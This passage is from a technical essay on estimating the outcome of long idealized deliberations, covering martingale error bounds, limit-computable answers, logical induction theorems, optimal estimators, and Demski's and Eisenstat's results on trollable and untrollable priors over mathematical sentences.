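The drop in expected squared error between two times equals the expected squared change in the estimate. A square can't be negative, so the expected squared error never rises. Mathematicians call a sequence of estimates that obeys iterated expectations a martingale. MIT OpenCourseWare's *18.175 Lecture 28* proves the step about the product for martingales in general. Augenblick and Rabin state the resulting equality both for probabilities of a yes-or-no answer and for estimates of a quantity.

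The identity explains the difference between the sum and the parity. Between steps 25 and 75 of the independent sum, the estimate changes by the total of 50 coin tosses, whose expected square is 50, and the error drops by 50. The parity estimate doesn't move for 99 steps, so its error can't fall. At the last step the estimate moves up or down by 0.5, and the error falls by the square of that, 0.25, which is all the error there was. The identity ensures that the error never rises, but it doesn't determine when the error falls, so the whole drop can come at the last step.

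The table gives the average squared error in each case and the condition of the theorem that it keeps or breaks.

| Case | Step 0 | Step 25 | Step 50 | Step 75 | Step 100 | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent sum | 100 | 75 | 50 | 25 | 0 | All hold |
| Parity | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | All hold |
| Independent sum, only runs that end at 0 | 0 | 18.9 | 25.3 | 18.9 | 0 | Right probabilities, but the average leaves out the other runs |
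| Cancelling considerations | 0 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 0 | Wrong probabilities |

The theorem also applies only if the forecaster remembers what they have learned. If they could remember only the latest 25 considerations of the independent sum, their expected squared error would fall to 75 by step 25 and stay there, even after the panel had finished.

### Checking the forecaster from the movements alone

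Because the identity links movement to learning, an observer can sometimes criticize a forecaster without knowing the output. Suppose a forecaster starts at 0.5 on a yes-or-no verdict and eventually learns the answer. If they reason correctly, the squared changes in their probability add up to 0.25 on average, and Augenblick and Rabin prove that the total exceeds 2.69 at most 5 per cent of the time. Each swing between 0.1 and 0.9 adds 0.64, so a forecaster who made five of them would almost certainly be overreacting.

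The identity describes ideal reasoners, but among more than three thousand people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, beliefs moved about 20 per cent more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. In prices for sporting events on the betting exchange Betfair, movement and uncertainty reduction were close to equal once rapid changes that looked like trading noise were removed.

The test is less useful when the output is a quantity, such as the score that the simulated thinker's utility function gives to an outcome. An estimate that bounces between 0.01 and 0.99 a hundred times looks absurd if the answer must be 0 or 1, but if the answer could be ten billion or minus ten billion, a tiny shift in the probability of an extreme result would justify each bounce. The observer therefore can't say that the estimates moved too much without knowing how uncertain the forecaster was about the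 quantity. Very small movements are inconclusive even for yes-or-no questions. The politician's chances might rise slightly every day through a year without a gaffe, and a correct forecaster's probability would rise with them.

The test doesn't detect the cancelling considerations. At every step of every run, the forecaster's estimate moves up or down by 1, so the squared change is 1, and the expected squared error they claim also falls by 1, as the test requires. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that someone whose beliefs would be correct for a different process passes the test. The law of iterated expectations holds under the forecaster's own probabilities even if those probabilities are wrong.

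Feedback from finished deliberations would quickly expose the mistake. Independent considerations sum to exactly 0 only about 8 per cent of the time, so the probability of getting that result in three deliberations in a row would be about 1 in 2,000. The thousand-year panel has no record of finished deliberations to check against.

### A deliberation with no last day

All of these panels are known to stop at step 100. Christiano's suggestion of letting a deliberation run until one could expect it to have converged sets no fixed stopping step. One could define the output as the answer that the panel eventually gives and never changes. Two papers in the same 1965 issue of *The Journal of Symbolic Logic* studied procedures of this kind. Gold (1965), in *Limiting recursion*, considered programs that produce an endless series of guesses, and counted a problem as solved in the limit if from some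 point on all the guesses are correct and the same. Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, asked which yes-or-no questions a machine can settle if it may change its answer any finite number of times and nobody has to be able to tell when it has finished.

Suppose the panel runs a program that searches for a fatal flaw in the plan to settle other star systems. The program stops if it finds one and otherwise runs forever. The panel's answer is "go ahead" until the search stops, and "don't" from then on. The answer changes at most once, so the output exists. If the search stops, everyone knows the answer is final. If there is no flaw, the panel gives the right answer from the first day but never finds out that it is right.

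No general method can determine when such a search has changed its answer for the last time. If one could, anyone could find out whether a given program ever halts by waiting until the method showed that the answer was final, then reading it. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for all programs. A long period without a change doesn't show that the answer is final either, because a search can run for any length of time before it stops.

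Putnam showed that trial-and-error procedures can answer exactly those questions that an ordinary program could answer if it were told which programs halt. He also looked at procedures with a fixed limit on how many times they can change their answer. With such a limit, an observer can be certain that an answer is final only after seeing the procedure use up all its changes. For example, a panel might run 100 searches and answer yes if the number that eventually stop is odd. Its answer can change up to 100 times, once for each search that stops. Unless all 100 stop, the procedure never reaches its limit, and another search could always stop and reverse the answer.

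If a forecaster assigns a probability to every program that the panel might be running, the chance that another change is still to come shrinks towards 0 as time passes. The remaining difficulty is calculating how long to wait. Suppose the forecaster can compute each program's probability and, for any small number, a time after which the chance of another change is below that number. For a program with a probability of one in a million, the forecaster could wait until the chance of any further change is below one in ten million. If the program hasn't halted by then, it never will, since a later halt would be a change with a probability of at least one in a million. The same calculation would work for every program with a positive probability, so the forecaster could decide whether each of them halts, which Turing proved impossible.

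This rules out a method that works for every deliberation, but people might still be able to prove that a particular panel's answer will settle by a certain date. Christiano asked only that one could *expect* adequate convergence, which is weaker than being certain of it, but someone still has to justify that expectation from facts about the panel. The thousand-year panel's rules avoid the difficulty by fixing an end date in advance. This changes the output, because the last day's answer counts even if one more day would have reversed it.

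## A logical inductor's prices for deliberations that have not finished

The ideal forecaster in the small models started with a probability for every way the deliberation could go and had all the computing power it needed. A forecaster facing a real computation has limited time and no ready-made probabilities, yet the usual probability axioms require it to be certain of the verdict from the start. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues weaken the betting argument behind those axioms, requiring only that no efficient betting strategy with limited risk can make unlimited money. A logical inductor is any computable sequence of probabilities that meets this requirement. Theorems about calibration and learning follow from the requirement, though neither is part of it.

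### Shares in a verdict

A logical inductor gives every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, a price between 0 and 1, which serves as the sentence's probability. At a price of 0.7, a share in the sentence costs 70 cents and is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The inductor revises its prices each day. A day is a stage of computation, and later days may take more computing time.

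To apply this to reflection, we can consider an endless numbered list of idealized deliberations, each with its own members, library and rules. Sentence *n*, written φₙ, states that deliberation *n* ends in yes. A program can write φₙ quickly, because the sentence only describes where the deliberation starts and how it proceeds. Running the deliberation takes much longer, so its verdict is not available on day *n*, but the market still has to give φₙ a price that day, written Pₙ(φₙ).

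Verdicts reach the market through a deductive process, a program that publishes theorems a few at a time. In the paper's standard example, by day *n* the process has published every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most *n* characters. The full record of a deliberation is a proof of its verdict, so the process eventually publishes every verdict.

A trader is a program that takes the day's number and the price history as input, then places orders. It is efficient if the time it takes to write its order on day *n* grows no faster than some polynomial in *n*, such as *n*³. Because its shares may not pay out for a long time, the definition calculates what the trader would be worth each day under every assignment of true and false to sentences that the theorems published so far don't contradict. The trader *exploits* the market if these values, taken over all days, never drop below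 some fixed floor but have no upper limit. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market.

Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem is proved on day 20, the trader has risked at most $10 and then gains 50 cents a day without limit. A trader can also exploit a market through shares that never pay out. Suppose arithmetic proves that at least one of two sentences is true but cannot prove either of them, and their shares cost 20 and 30 cents. A share of each costs 50 cents in total, but the pair is worth at least a dollar under every assignment of truth values not yet ruled out. Related sentences therefore constrain each other's prices even if neither is ever decided.

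Traders must also respond continuously to prices, so that a tiny change in a price changes an order only slightly. Otherwise some sentences about their own prices might have no workable price. Suppose panel *n* looks up the day-*n* price of its own yes, and answers yes exactly when that price is below 80 cents. A trader who bought at every price below 80 cents and sold at every other price would always win. A continuous trader who buys at low prices and sells at high ones must do nothing at some price in between, and the market can settle there. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of such a sentence approaches 80 cents as *n* grows, and comes so close that no efficient trader can predict whether it will be above or below 80 cents. Christiano dealt with a similar loop by letting *J* answer at random. The market can still set a price when a panel reacts against its own forecast,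 but that price gives no information about the merits of the question.

### Computing the prices

The paper gives an algorithm that meets the criterion for any deductive process. It starts from a list of all efficient traders and merges them into one "trading firm". Trader number *k* joins on day *k*. For every whole number *b*, the firm includes a copy of that trader with a budget of *b* dollars, scaling down any order that could lose more than that. It then divides the copy's orders by 2^(*k*+*b*). With these weights, all the copies together can never lose more than $2, so if any one of them made an unlimited profit, the firm would too.

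The firm's order depends on the prices. Each day, the algorithm finds prices at which that order can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. Such prices exist by Brouwer's fixed point theorem, which Christiano also used to show that considered judgment has a fixed point. The permitted gains shrink fast enough that their total stays finite, so the firm can't exploit the market, and neither can any efficient trader.

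### Patterns without exceptions

If every deliberation on the list ends in yes, Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 1 as *n* grows, by the theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues call Provability Induction. If every deliberation ends in no, it approaches 0. *Inductive Coherence* required much the same of its approximations, but here this property follows from the betting criterion.

"Logical Induction" gives the example of a slow program called prg, which returns 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although no proof covers all inputs at once. Running prg on any given input *n* proves that the result is one of the three, but the run may not finish until day *f*(*n*), long after day *n*. The price of "prg(*n*) is 0, 1 or 2" on day *n* still approaches 1 as *n* grows, however fast *f* grows. The paper compares this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying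 enough of the earlier ones.

To see why the theorem holds, suppose the price of φₙ kept dipping below 90 cents. A trader could buy one share at a dip, wait for that deliberation to finish, and collect the dollar before buying again at the next dip. It would never have more than 90 cents at risk and would gain at least 10 cents each round, forever.

This trader waits for one share to pay out before buying the next, which also suggests why the theorem does not say how soon its result holds. If deliberation *n* finishes on day 2ⁿ, a trader who buys a share in deliberation 10 collects on day 1,024. If it then buys a share in deliberation 1,024, it collects on a day whose number has 309 digits. A cleverer trader would make money faster, as the paper acknowledges, but the criterion rules out only unlimited profit, however slowly it accumulates.

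The market's prices also come to reflect relations between verdicts. Suppose the deliberations come in groups of seven, and the rules ensure that exactly three in each group end in yes. The seven day-*n* prices for the *n*th group then approach a total of 3, even if nobody can tell which three will say yes. Suppose instead that every panel that rejects a certain argument in its first year ends in no. In the limit, the price of a no must then be at least as high as the price of "the panel rejects the argument in its first year". The first year takes much less computation than the full thousand, so the market can use the result of a short calculation to price the verdict of a long one.

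Preemptive Learning covers estimates that the market reaches partway through a deliberation:

lim inf Pₙ(φₙ) = lim inf (highest price of φₙ on or after day *n*).

Suppose each panel publishes an interim report, and the price of a yes always climbs to at least 0.7 at some point afterwards. Then the prices on day *n*, before the report is out, must also eventually stay at 0.7 or more, apart from dips that shrink toward zero. Otherwise, a trader could profit by buying before the report and reselling after it, without waiting for any verdict. A matching theorem covers prices that always fall. Neither result helps much if half the reports raise the price, half lower it, and nobody can tell beforehand which will do which.

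These results partly cover the panel that answers "go ahead" until a search finds a fatal flaw. If none of the searches in a list ever stops, then for any computable function *f*, however fast it grows, the day-*n* price of "search *n* stops within *f*(*n*) steps" approaches 0. A reversal within any computable time limit therefore ends up priced near 0. But if arithmetic can't prove that a particular search never stops, the price of "this search stops eventually" stays above some positive level forever, so the price of "go ahead" being the panel's final answer never approaches 1.

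### Frequencies, and a record that never settles

Most lists of deliberations would contain both yeses and noes. *Inductive Coherence* left this case open, but the betting criterion covers it. Suppose 70 per cent of the deliberations end in yes in the long run, and no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's prices, selects a group with a different long-run frequency. Then Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 0.7. If the price kept dropping to 0.6, a trader who bought at those dips would gain about 10 cents a share on average. For the same reason, the price of "this remote digit of pi is a 7" approaches 0.1, provided the digits are that hard to predict.

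Recurring Calibration is the corresponding theorem for lists that may have more structure. For example, suppose the price of φₙ is between 0.75 and 0.85 on infinitely many days. If the fraction of the sentences from those days that are true converges to a limit, that limit is between 0.75 and 0.85. If the fraction doesn't converge, it still comes arbitrarily close to that range infinitely often.

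A good reasoner can look badly calibrated on a list of sentences if the fraction that are true never settles. Garrabrant and colleagues construct a list whose sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Every sentence in a cluster claims that the same digit of pi is even, and each cluster uses a new digit. From the fourth cluster on, the digits are so remote that nobody could write out their positions in full. Anyone who can't predict these digits should give every sentence a probability of 1/2.

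Suppose the fourth cluster is true and the fifth is false. By the end of the fourth, the reasoner has assigned 50 per cent to 1,111 sentences, of which at least 1,000, or 90 per cent, were true. By the end of the fifth, the total is 11,111 sentences, of which at most 1,111, or 10 per cent, were true. Each cluster is about nine times as large as all the earlier ones combined, so the share of true sentences keeps swinging for as long as both true and false clusters keep appearing.

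The record passes through 50 per cent on each swing, which is all that Recurring Calibration requires, but doesn't stay there long. If the first four clusters are true and the fifth is false, it reaches 50 per cent at sentence 2,222 and stays between 45 and 55 per cent for about 450 of the fifth cluster's 10,000 sentences. Somebody who audited the reasoner on a random day would probably find them badly calibrated, even though their mean squared error is 0.25 throughout, like Omar's.

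The verdicts of real deliberations could easily be correlated. A thousand panels might consider a thousand different questions about the distant future, and all of their verdicts might depend on whether they accept the same argument about obligations to people who don't yet exist. A forecaster who correctly gave that argument an even chance of being accepted would then err in the same direction on all thousand panels. One could try to separate bad luck from bad judgment by checking conditional probabilities, such as the probability of the next verdict given all the earlier ones. The paper argues that this doesn't help, partly because *n* − 1 earlier sentences can be true or false in 2^(*n*−1) combinations, and small errors across so many cases would overwhelm the answer.

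Calibration is also easy to fake. Suppose only seven of a forecaster's ten "80 per cent" claims came true. If the forecaster then announces 80 per cent for five claims they are sure of, their record becomes 12 out of 15, or 80 per cent.

Recurring Unbiasedness guards against this. An observer can use any efficient rule to choose which sentences to count, including one that depends continuously on past and present prices. The market's bias is the average of price minus truth value (1 or 0) over the counted sentences. If the rule counts infinitely many sentences, the bias comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often, and if it converges, it converges to 0. So the market can't keep overpricing panels with more economists than philosophers by a steady 5 cents. For clusters, though, the theorem allows the same long swings as before.

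### What the feedback condition demands

Unbiasedness From Feedback removes the swings by having the observer count fewer bets. It guarantees that the bias on the counted sentences converges to 0 if a computation can determine whether each one is true by about the time the next one comes up.

The number of bets the observer can count depends on how quickly the deliberations lengthen along the list. In the table, the first counted bet is on deliberation 10, on day 10, and each later one can come only after the previous verdict is known.

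| Day on which verdict *n* is known | Counted bets | Number in the first million days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2*n* | 10, 20, 40, 80, ... | 17 |
| *n*² | 10, 100, 10,000, 100,000,000, ... | 3 |
| 2ⁿ | 10, 1,024, then a number with 309 digits, ... | 2 |

In the last case the market prices a million deliberations in a million days, but the theorem applies to a record that contains only two of them. An observer could start from deliberation 11 and get a different sparse record with the same guarantee, but no such record includes most of the bets. The problem is worse for the clusters. To keep such a record, an observer would have to count one sentence, wait for somebody to compute its digit, and then count a sentence from a later cluster. The recorded forecasts of 1/2 would look right in the long run, but after the first few clusters the waits would be unimaginably long.

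For thousand-year panels, the tenth counted bet would come at least nine thousand years after the first. Starting a thousand panels at once wouldn't help, because all their verdicts would arrive on the same day and a forecaster would have no feedback until then. If the panels share a crucial argument, the thousand verdicts may also amount to a single piece of evidence.

Short deliberations give feedback sooner, but the theorem compares prices with verdicts only for the sentences it counts. A good record on one-year panels therefore doesn't guarantee accurate prices for longer ones.

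### Why the next revision has no predictable direction

A logical inductor's future prices are outputs of a program, so the market can price claims about them today. The paper defines the expectation of an unknown number between 0 and 1 as an average of prices, such as those of the hundred sentences "it is greater than 0", "it is greater than 0.01" and so on up to "it is greater than 0.99". The precision increases as the days pass.

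As *n* grows, a logical inductor's day-*n* expectation of an unknown quantity gets arbitrarily close to its day-*n* expectation of what it will expect on a later day *f*(*n*). This theorem, called Expected Future Expectations, holds for any such function *f* that is not too hard to compute. For a yes-or-no verdict, today's price approaches today's expectation of the later price. The theorem is an approximate form of the rule of iterated expectations for a reasoner whose only new information comes from computing.

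Suppose an interim vote will move the price of a yes to 0.8 or 0.4, with equal probability. Today's price should then be 0.6. If the price were 0.5 at this stage in many deliberations, a trader could keep buying at 0.5 and reselling at an average of 0.6.

Under Self-Trust, the market also treats its later prices as better informed. Very roughly, its current probability for φ, given that φ's price will later exceed 0.95, is at least about 0.95, even if φ now looks unlikely. The precise theorem uses a gradual threshold instead of a sharp one, which allows sensible exceptions. One example is the sentence "my price on day *f*(*n*) will be below 0.5". If the price that day is exactly 0.5, the sentence is false, so a logical inductor's probability for the sentence, given that price, is near 0 rather than 0.5.

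The error can still grow from one step to the next, as it did in many runs of the small models. For example, it grows if the vote moves the price from 0.6 to 0.8 and the verdict is no. Self-Trust doesn't guarantee improvement on average either, because it describes only what a logical inductor expects of its later prices. The forecaster who didn't know about the cancelling considerations also expected to improve at every step.

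A logical inductor would eventually do better than that forecaster, given an endless list of deliberations in which the second half of the arguments cancels the first. The sentence "deliberation *n* has a total of 0" would be true every time, so by Provability Induction its price would approach 1, and the first half would stop affecting the market's prices. But the theorem doesn't determine how many deliberations this takes, so early in the list the market might make the same mistake as the forecaster.

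### One deliberation, run once or never

An agent whose goal depends on a single panel needs a good price for one sentence, and needs it soon. All of these theorems guarantee that, for any margin of error, the day-*n* prices eventually stay within it, but they put no limit on how many days that takes.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable function could give such a limit for all theorems. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any margin and name a day after which the sentence's price must be within that margin of 1 if the sentence is a theorem. Two searches run at once could then decide whether any sentence is a theorem, which no program can do for a theory as strong as arithmetic. The first search looks for a proof, and succeeds if the sentence is a theorem. The second looks for a margin, and a day after the one named for it, at which the price is still further than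 that margin below 1. It succeeds if the sentence isn't a theorem, because the paper also proves that the price of a non-theorem approaches a limit below 1. The argument doesn't rule out a usable limit for deliberations with a known last day, but the criterion alone doesn't provide one.

The definition of a logical inductor does not constrain its prices on any particular day. If two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is. For example, a logical inductor would still be one if every price on day 23 were changed to 0, because no trader can make an unlimited profit in a finite number of days.

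Suppose the thousand-year panel would answer no, and the market will have its verdict by day 365,000. If the price of a yes were changed to 0.97 on every day until then, the market would still satisfy the criterion and so keep every property described above. The criterion rules out such mispricing across an endless list of panels, but for any one panel it is no stricter than the requirement on the early approximations, which only had to converge.

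Even if an agent uses a particular algorithm whose prices nobody has deliberately spoiled, the early prices depend on the arbitrary order in which the algorithm lists the traders. A trader that predicts panels well but is hundredth on the list can't trade before day 100, and the firm divides its orders by at least 2^101. Traders nearer the top that predict panels badly could outweigh it for a long time. Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors are not for practical use and compare them to Solomonoff induction, an ideal method for predicting observations, which no computer can carry out exactly.

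*Logical Induction* (2016) also notes that admitting only faster traders, such as those that need at most about *n*² steps, would give "dumber" inductors that run more quickly. This changes which patterns the market must learn, but the requirement is still only that no admitted trader makes an unlimited profit. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, states the criterion in the same form and applies it to programs that must decide whether to cooperate with each other. Earlier designs cooperate only if they find a certain proof within a fixed amount of computation, whereas a logical inductor could give a probability that the opponent will cooperate before the search for a proof has finished. A program that relies on this probability has the same difficulty as the agent with one panel, since it needs a price for this particular opponent before the game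 starts.

The best reply to the objection is that a claim about any deliberation belongs to sequences of related claims. The paper makes this point about the claim that prg returns 17 on input 32. That claim belongs to the sequence "prg(*n*) = 17", where *n* ranges over the inputs, and to the sequence "prg(32) = *n*", where *n* ranges over the possible results. Each sequence constrains the price somewhat. Similarly, our panel's verdict on settling other star systems belongs to a list of different panels' verdicts on the same question, a list of the same panel's verdicts on different questions, and a list of the votes the panel would take if it stopped after one year, two years and so on. Some members of these lists take little computation to work out. A price set without regard to any of those would be part of a pattern of errors that some trader could eventually profit from.

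This is a good account of where evidence about an unrun deliberation comes from, and it matches what a sensible person would do, but it doesn't turn the theorems into a guarantee about the panel. The panel occupies one position on each list, and the list reliably constrains prices only after some unknown position. Garrabrant and colleagues write that it is "hard to say" whether a logical inductor will correctly price one particular claim about its own prices, because that depends on whether the market has learned how the claim works yet. An agent would likewise need some reason outside the criterion to think that its market had already learned enough about panels.

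The lists can also imply different prices. Suppose panels with these rules answer yes to 80 per cent of all questions, but panels of every kind answer yes to only 30 per cent of questions about settling space. If many panels with these rules had considered questions about space, the market could learn how often they answer yes to them, but if ours is the first, neither figure determines the price.

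Another approach makes the choice of family explicit. Vanessa Kosoy, who raised the complexity objection to Christiano's proposal, developed it with Alexander Appel in 2016 and called it optimal polynomial-time estimators. They start from a probability distribution over questions for each level of difficulty. An efficient estimator is optimal if no other efficient estimator's mean squared error is lower by more than an amount that shrinks towards 0 as the difficulty grows. The estimator is scored on the whole distribution at once, whereas a logical inductor works through a list over time and traders' bets correct its persistent mistakes. Optimality is closer to what an agent needs to know when choosing among estimators, because it concerns the size of their errors.

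Optimality is still a claim about an average, so an optimal estimator can be badly wrong about our panel if the distribution gives its question a tiny probability. The optimal estimate also depends on which distribution is chosen. If no efficient method can sort the questions any further, the optimal estimate is 0.8 under a distribution over everything that panels like ours might consider, but 0.3 under a distribution over space questions put to panels of every kind. In the earlier choice between action A, worth 10 if the panel would say yes, and action B, worth 6 either way, A has the higher expected value under the first estimate and B under the second.

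## How the order of true arguments can swing a reasoner's estimate

An agent that runs only part of a reflection has to choose which part to run first, and that choice can affect its estimate even if every argument it meets is sound. Abram Demski proved that if a reasoner updates on mathematical proofs in the ordinary Bayesian way, someone can drive its belief in an unsettled claim up and down as far and as often as they like by showing it only true theorems in a well-chosen order. Demski calls such a reasoner trollable.

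### How a troll lowers a belief

Suppose a mathematician called Nadia assigns a probability to every sentence of arithmetic. Her probabilities respect the logic of "and", "or" and "not", although she may miss deeper consequences. A program can calculate each probability exactly. She never assigns probability 0 to a theorem, so she can update on any theorem she sees proved.

Let *x* be a sentence that nobody has settled yet, such as "the panel answers yes". A troll can lower Nadia's belief in *x* in three steps, using a proof that Demski credits mainly to Scott Garrabrant:

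1. Find a theorem *t* that Nadia thinks is at most 50 per cent likely if *x* is true.
2. Prove to her that *x* implies *t*. This holds whatever *x* says, because a theorem follows from anything.
3. Let her update. She has to give up the possibility that *x* is true and *t* is false, which had at least half of *x*'s probability. She keeps every possibility in which *x* is false.

Each proof cuts the odds on *x* by at least half. For example, if Nadia gives 0.2 to "*x* and *t*", 0.3 to "*x* without *t*" and 0.5 to "not *x*", a proof that *x* implies *t* eliminates the 0.3, and her belief in *x* drops from 0.5 to 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. Ten such proofs reduce even odds to 1 to 1,024 or lower. To raise her belief, the troll does the same to "not *x*", and can keep switching direction unless the belief reaches exactly 0 or 1.

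The troll can always complete the first step. If Nadia gave every theorem more than a 50 per cent chance, given *x*, she would give every refutable sentence less than 50 per cent, because its negation is a theorem. A program could then separate provable sentences from refutable ones by comparing her probabilities with 50 per cent. Logicians have proved that no program can do this for arithmetic if it must answer for every sentence. A suitable *t* therefore exists, and the troll can find it by calculating Nadia's probability for each theorem in turn.

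Demski compares this to learning about the Banach–Tarski paradox. The axiom of choice, a standard assumption in mathematics, implies that one can cut a solid ball into a few pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Someone who finds that hard to believe may lose some confidence in the axiom.

Nadia's probabilities obey the rule of iterated expectations throughout. Before the troll's first proof, she gave "*x* implies *t*" a probability of 0.7. If that implication were false, *x* would have to be true. So she saw a 0.7 chance that her probability for *x* would move to 0.29 and a 0.3 chance that it would move to 1, which averages to 0.5. But it could never have moved to 1, because *t* is a theorem, and the troll can keep finding questions like this, where the only possible answer counts against *x*.

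*Embedded Agency* (2019) traces the problem to computable priors on mathematics, none of which contains a correct hypothesis. Suppose Nadia had given probability 0.01 to one complete assignment of true and false to every sentence that agreed with all the theorems and made *x* true. No theorem could eliminate it, so her belief in *x* could never fall below 0.01. But no program can generate such an assignment, and a reasoner whose probabilities come from a program can't give positive probability to one.

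Demski also tried having the reasoner update on the fact that *t* is provable, instead of on *t* itself. A troll could still manipulate the reasoner's beliefs, although under somewhat different conditions.

A troll can mislead Nadia about the panel's verdict only until she has the full record of its deliberation, but an agent needs its estimate before then. Demski was less worried about malicious trolls than about mathematicians who troll themselves by the order in which they look for proofs.

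### A prior that limits the swings

Sam Eisenstat found a way to avoid this problem, which Demski presented in *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018). Eisenstat gives every sentence a positive sampling weight, with the weights adding up to 1. He then imagines drawing sentences one after another, at random according to their weights, and rejecting any that contradicts the sentences already kept. The only contradictions that count are those a truth table would reveal, so a program can check for them. A sentence's probability is the chance that it is ever kept if the drawing goes on forever.

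Demski had already proposed a prior much like this. Eisenstat interpreted the sequence as the list of statements that the reasoner will see proved. When somebody proves *t*, the reasoner updates on "*t* came next in the sequence", which is a stronger claim than *t* alone. Later sentences are still drawn according to the same weights, but they must not contradict *t*.

The bounds on belief follow quickly. Write *μ*(*x*) for the weight of *x*. As long as the statements so far settle neither *x* nor its negation, *x* comes next with probability at least *μ*(*x*), because rejecting other sentences can only increase its share. If *x* comes next, it is in the sequence, so the probability of *x* is at least *μ*(*x*). By the same argument, the probability of "not *x*" is at least *μ*(not *x*). One of the two eventually appears, so their probabilities add up to 1, which gives

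*μ*(*x*) ≤ P(*x*) ≤ 1 − *μ*(not *x*).

A small example shows why the troll's method becomes less effective. Suppose that *x*, *t* and their negations have equal weights, and ignore all other sentences. The troll proves that *x* implies *t*. The next draw is *x* one time in four, which establishes *x*. Half the time it is "not *x*" or "not *t*", either of which now refutes *x*. One time in four it is *t*, which leaves *x* and its negation equally likely. Belief in *x* is therefore 1/4 + 1/8, or 0.375. Ten such theorems, each about a different *t* of the same weight, lower it to about 0.09, whereas they would lower Nadia's belief to below 0.001. Because the weights add up to 1, the troll also runs out of sentences with enough weight to have much effect.

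### Why the order stops mattering in the end

Suppose that *x* has weight 0.001 and the proofs never settle it. Some finite collection of sentences includes *x* and has all but 0.00001 of the total weight. In repeated draws, *x* comes up before anything outside the collection about 99 per cent of the time. When it does, the reasoner keeps it unless something earlier has already refuted it. Sentences outside the collection therefore have very little influence on whether *x* ends up in the sequence.

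A finite collection allows only finitely many combinations of true and false. Proofs can rule out some of these combinations, and after some point they rule out no more. From then on, belief in *x* can change by only about one percentage point. A larger collection gives a tighter limit, so belief in *x* converges.

Which combinations survive depends on which sentences somebody eventually proves, and the order of the proofs makes no difference. Two reasoners who meet the same theorems in different orders end up with the same beliefs. If the theorems include everything provable in arithmetic, the final beliefs are also fully coherent. But a troll who withholds some theorems forever can still change where the beliefs end up. (The prices of a logical inductor converge too, as Garrabrant and colleagues prove, because a trader could otherwise profit without limit from repeated swings.)

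### Stopping in the middle of a swing

The bounds let belief vary widely before convergence. If *x* and its negation each have weight 0.001, belief in *x* can still move between 0.001 and 0.999 until *x* is proved or disproved. Even 0.001 is a high weight, since at most a thousand sentences can have that much. If each extra character at least halves a sentence's weight, a sentence of a hundred characters has a weight below 10^-30. A sentence that describes a panel, its library and its rules would have far less, so the bounds would hardly constrain belief in the panel's verdict.

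Suppose that twenty people address the panel. Each of ten critics proves that a yes would imply some further claim, and each of ten defenders proves that a no would imply one. All of these claims are different, and the weights are equal, as in the example with *x* and *t*. An agent that uses Eisenstat's prior would estimate the probability of yes as follows:

| Order of speakers | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 |
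| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critics first | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Defenders first | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Alternating, a critic first | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

All three orders give the same estimate after twenty speakers, but an agent that stops after ten may have a very high or very low estimate. In the earlier choice between action A (10 for a yes, 0 for a no) and action B (6 either way), an agent that hears the defenders first and stops after ten chooses A, expecting about 9. After all twenty arguments, it would value A at 5 and choose B. If the panel would say yes, hearing the critics first leaves an agent's estimate further from that answer after ten speakers than it was before anyone spoke.

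Alternating the speakers keeps the estimate between 0.375 and 0.5 with no extra computation, but it requires knowing in advance which side each argument will help. Without that knowledge, the agent could still shuffle the speakers, which makes a long one-sided run unlikely.

### When the listener knows that someone chose the arguments

Eisenstat's reasoner makes no allowance for biased speakers. After hearing ten critics in a row, it still expects the next statement to be sampled with the same weights as before. A sensible listener would start to wonder why all the arguments favored one side.

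In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a "clever arguer" who may say only true things but can choose which ones. The arguer is selling a box that may contain a diamond, and he points out its blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds. Suppose half of all boxes contain a diamond, and there are ten such signs, each appearing independently on 60 per cent of diamond boxes and 40 per cent of empty ones. If you checked for one sign chosen at random and found it, the probability of a diamond would rise to 60 per cent. But more than 99 per cent of boxes of either kind have at least one sign, so if the seller always mentions one when he can, you learn almost nothing from his remark.

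If you know he would list every favourable sign and he mentions only the stamp, then the other nine are missing, and the probability of a diamond falls to about 4 per cent. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* reaches a similar conclusion by modelling arguments as random draws from a bell curve. Someone who hears a weak argument for a view, and knows the speaker selected it, may reasonably become less confident in the view.

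The remedy is to update on the fact that the speaker chose to make a statement, as well as on the statement. In 2020 Demski showed that this can be impossible to compute, even when the listener could easily predict what the speaker will say next. No program can calculate the listener's beliefs if she meets three conditions. She is certain that the speaker says only true things. She never gives a claim and its negation probabilities that add up to more than 1. She gives a positive probability to every list of statements that a program could generate, because the speaker might be reciting any of them.

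Suppose the speaker recites the theorems of arithmetic in an order that some program generates. The listener gave this list some probability at the start, and that probability rises past 0.6 as one theorem after another matches it. She then thinks the speaker is at least 60 per cent likely to recite any given theorem eventually. Since she trusts the speaker, she must give every theorem a probability of at least 0.6, including those she hasn't heard, and so must give every refutable sentence at most 0.4. Her beliefs now separate provable sentences from refutable ones, which no program can do.

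This listener could run the speaker's program to find the next statement, but she can't compute whether a given sentence will *ever* appear on the list. Eisenstat's prior avoids this problem by violating the third condition. It treats every statement as a fresh random draw, so it gives probability 0 to the speaker following any particular endless list. An agent that studies a reflection must likewise rule out certain explanations of how the arguments were chosen so that it can calculate an estimate.

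### Panels whose verdict depends on the agenda

In Eisenstat's construction, a different order of the same proofs leads to the same final beliefs. Human deliberation may lack this property, because early decisions can close off later ones. Suppose the twelve members of the panel vote on three claims:

| Members | Future people matter as much as we do | If they do, we should settle space | We should settle space |
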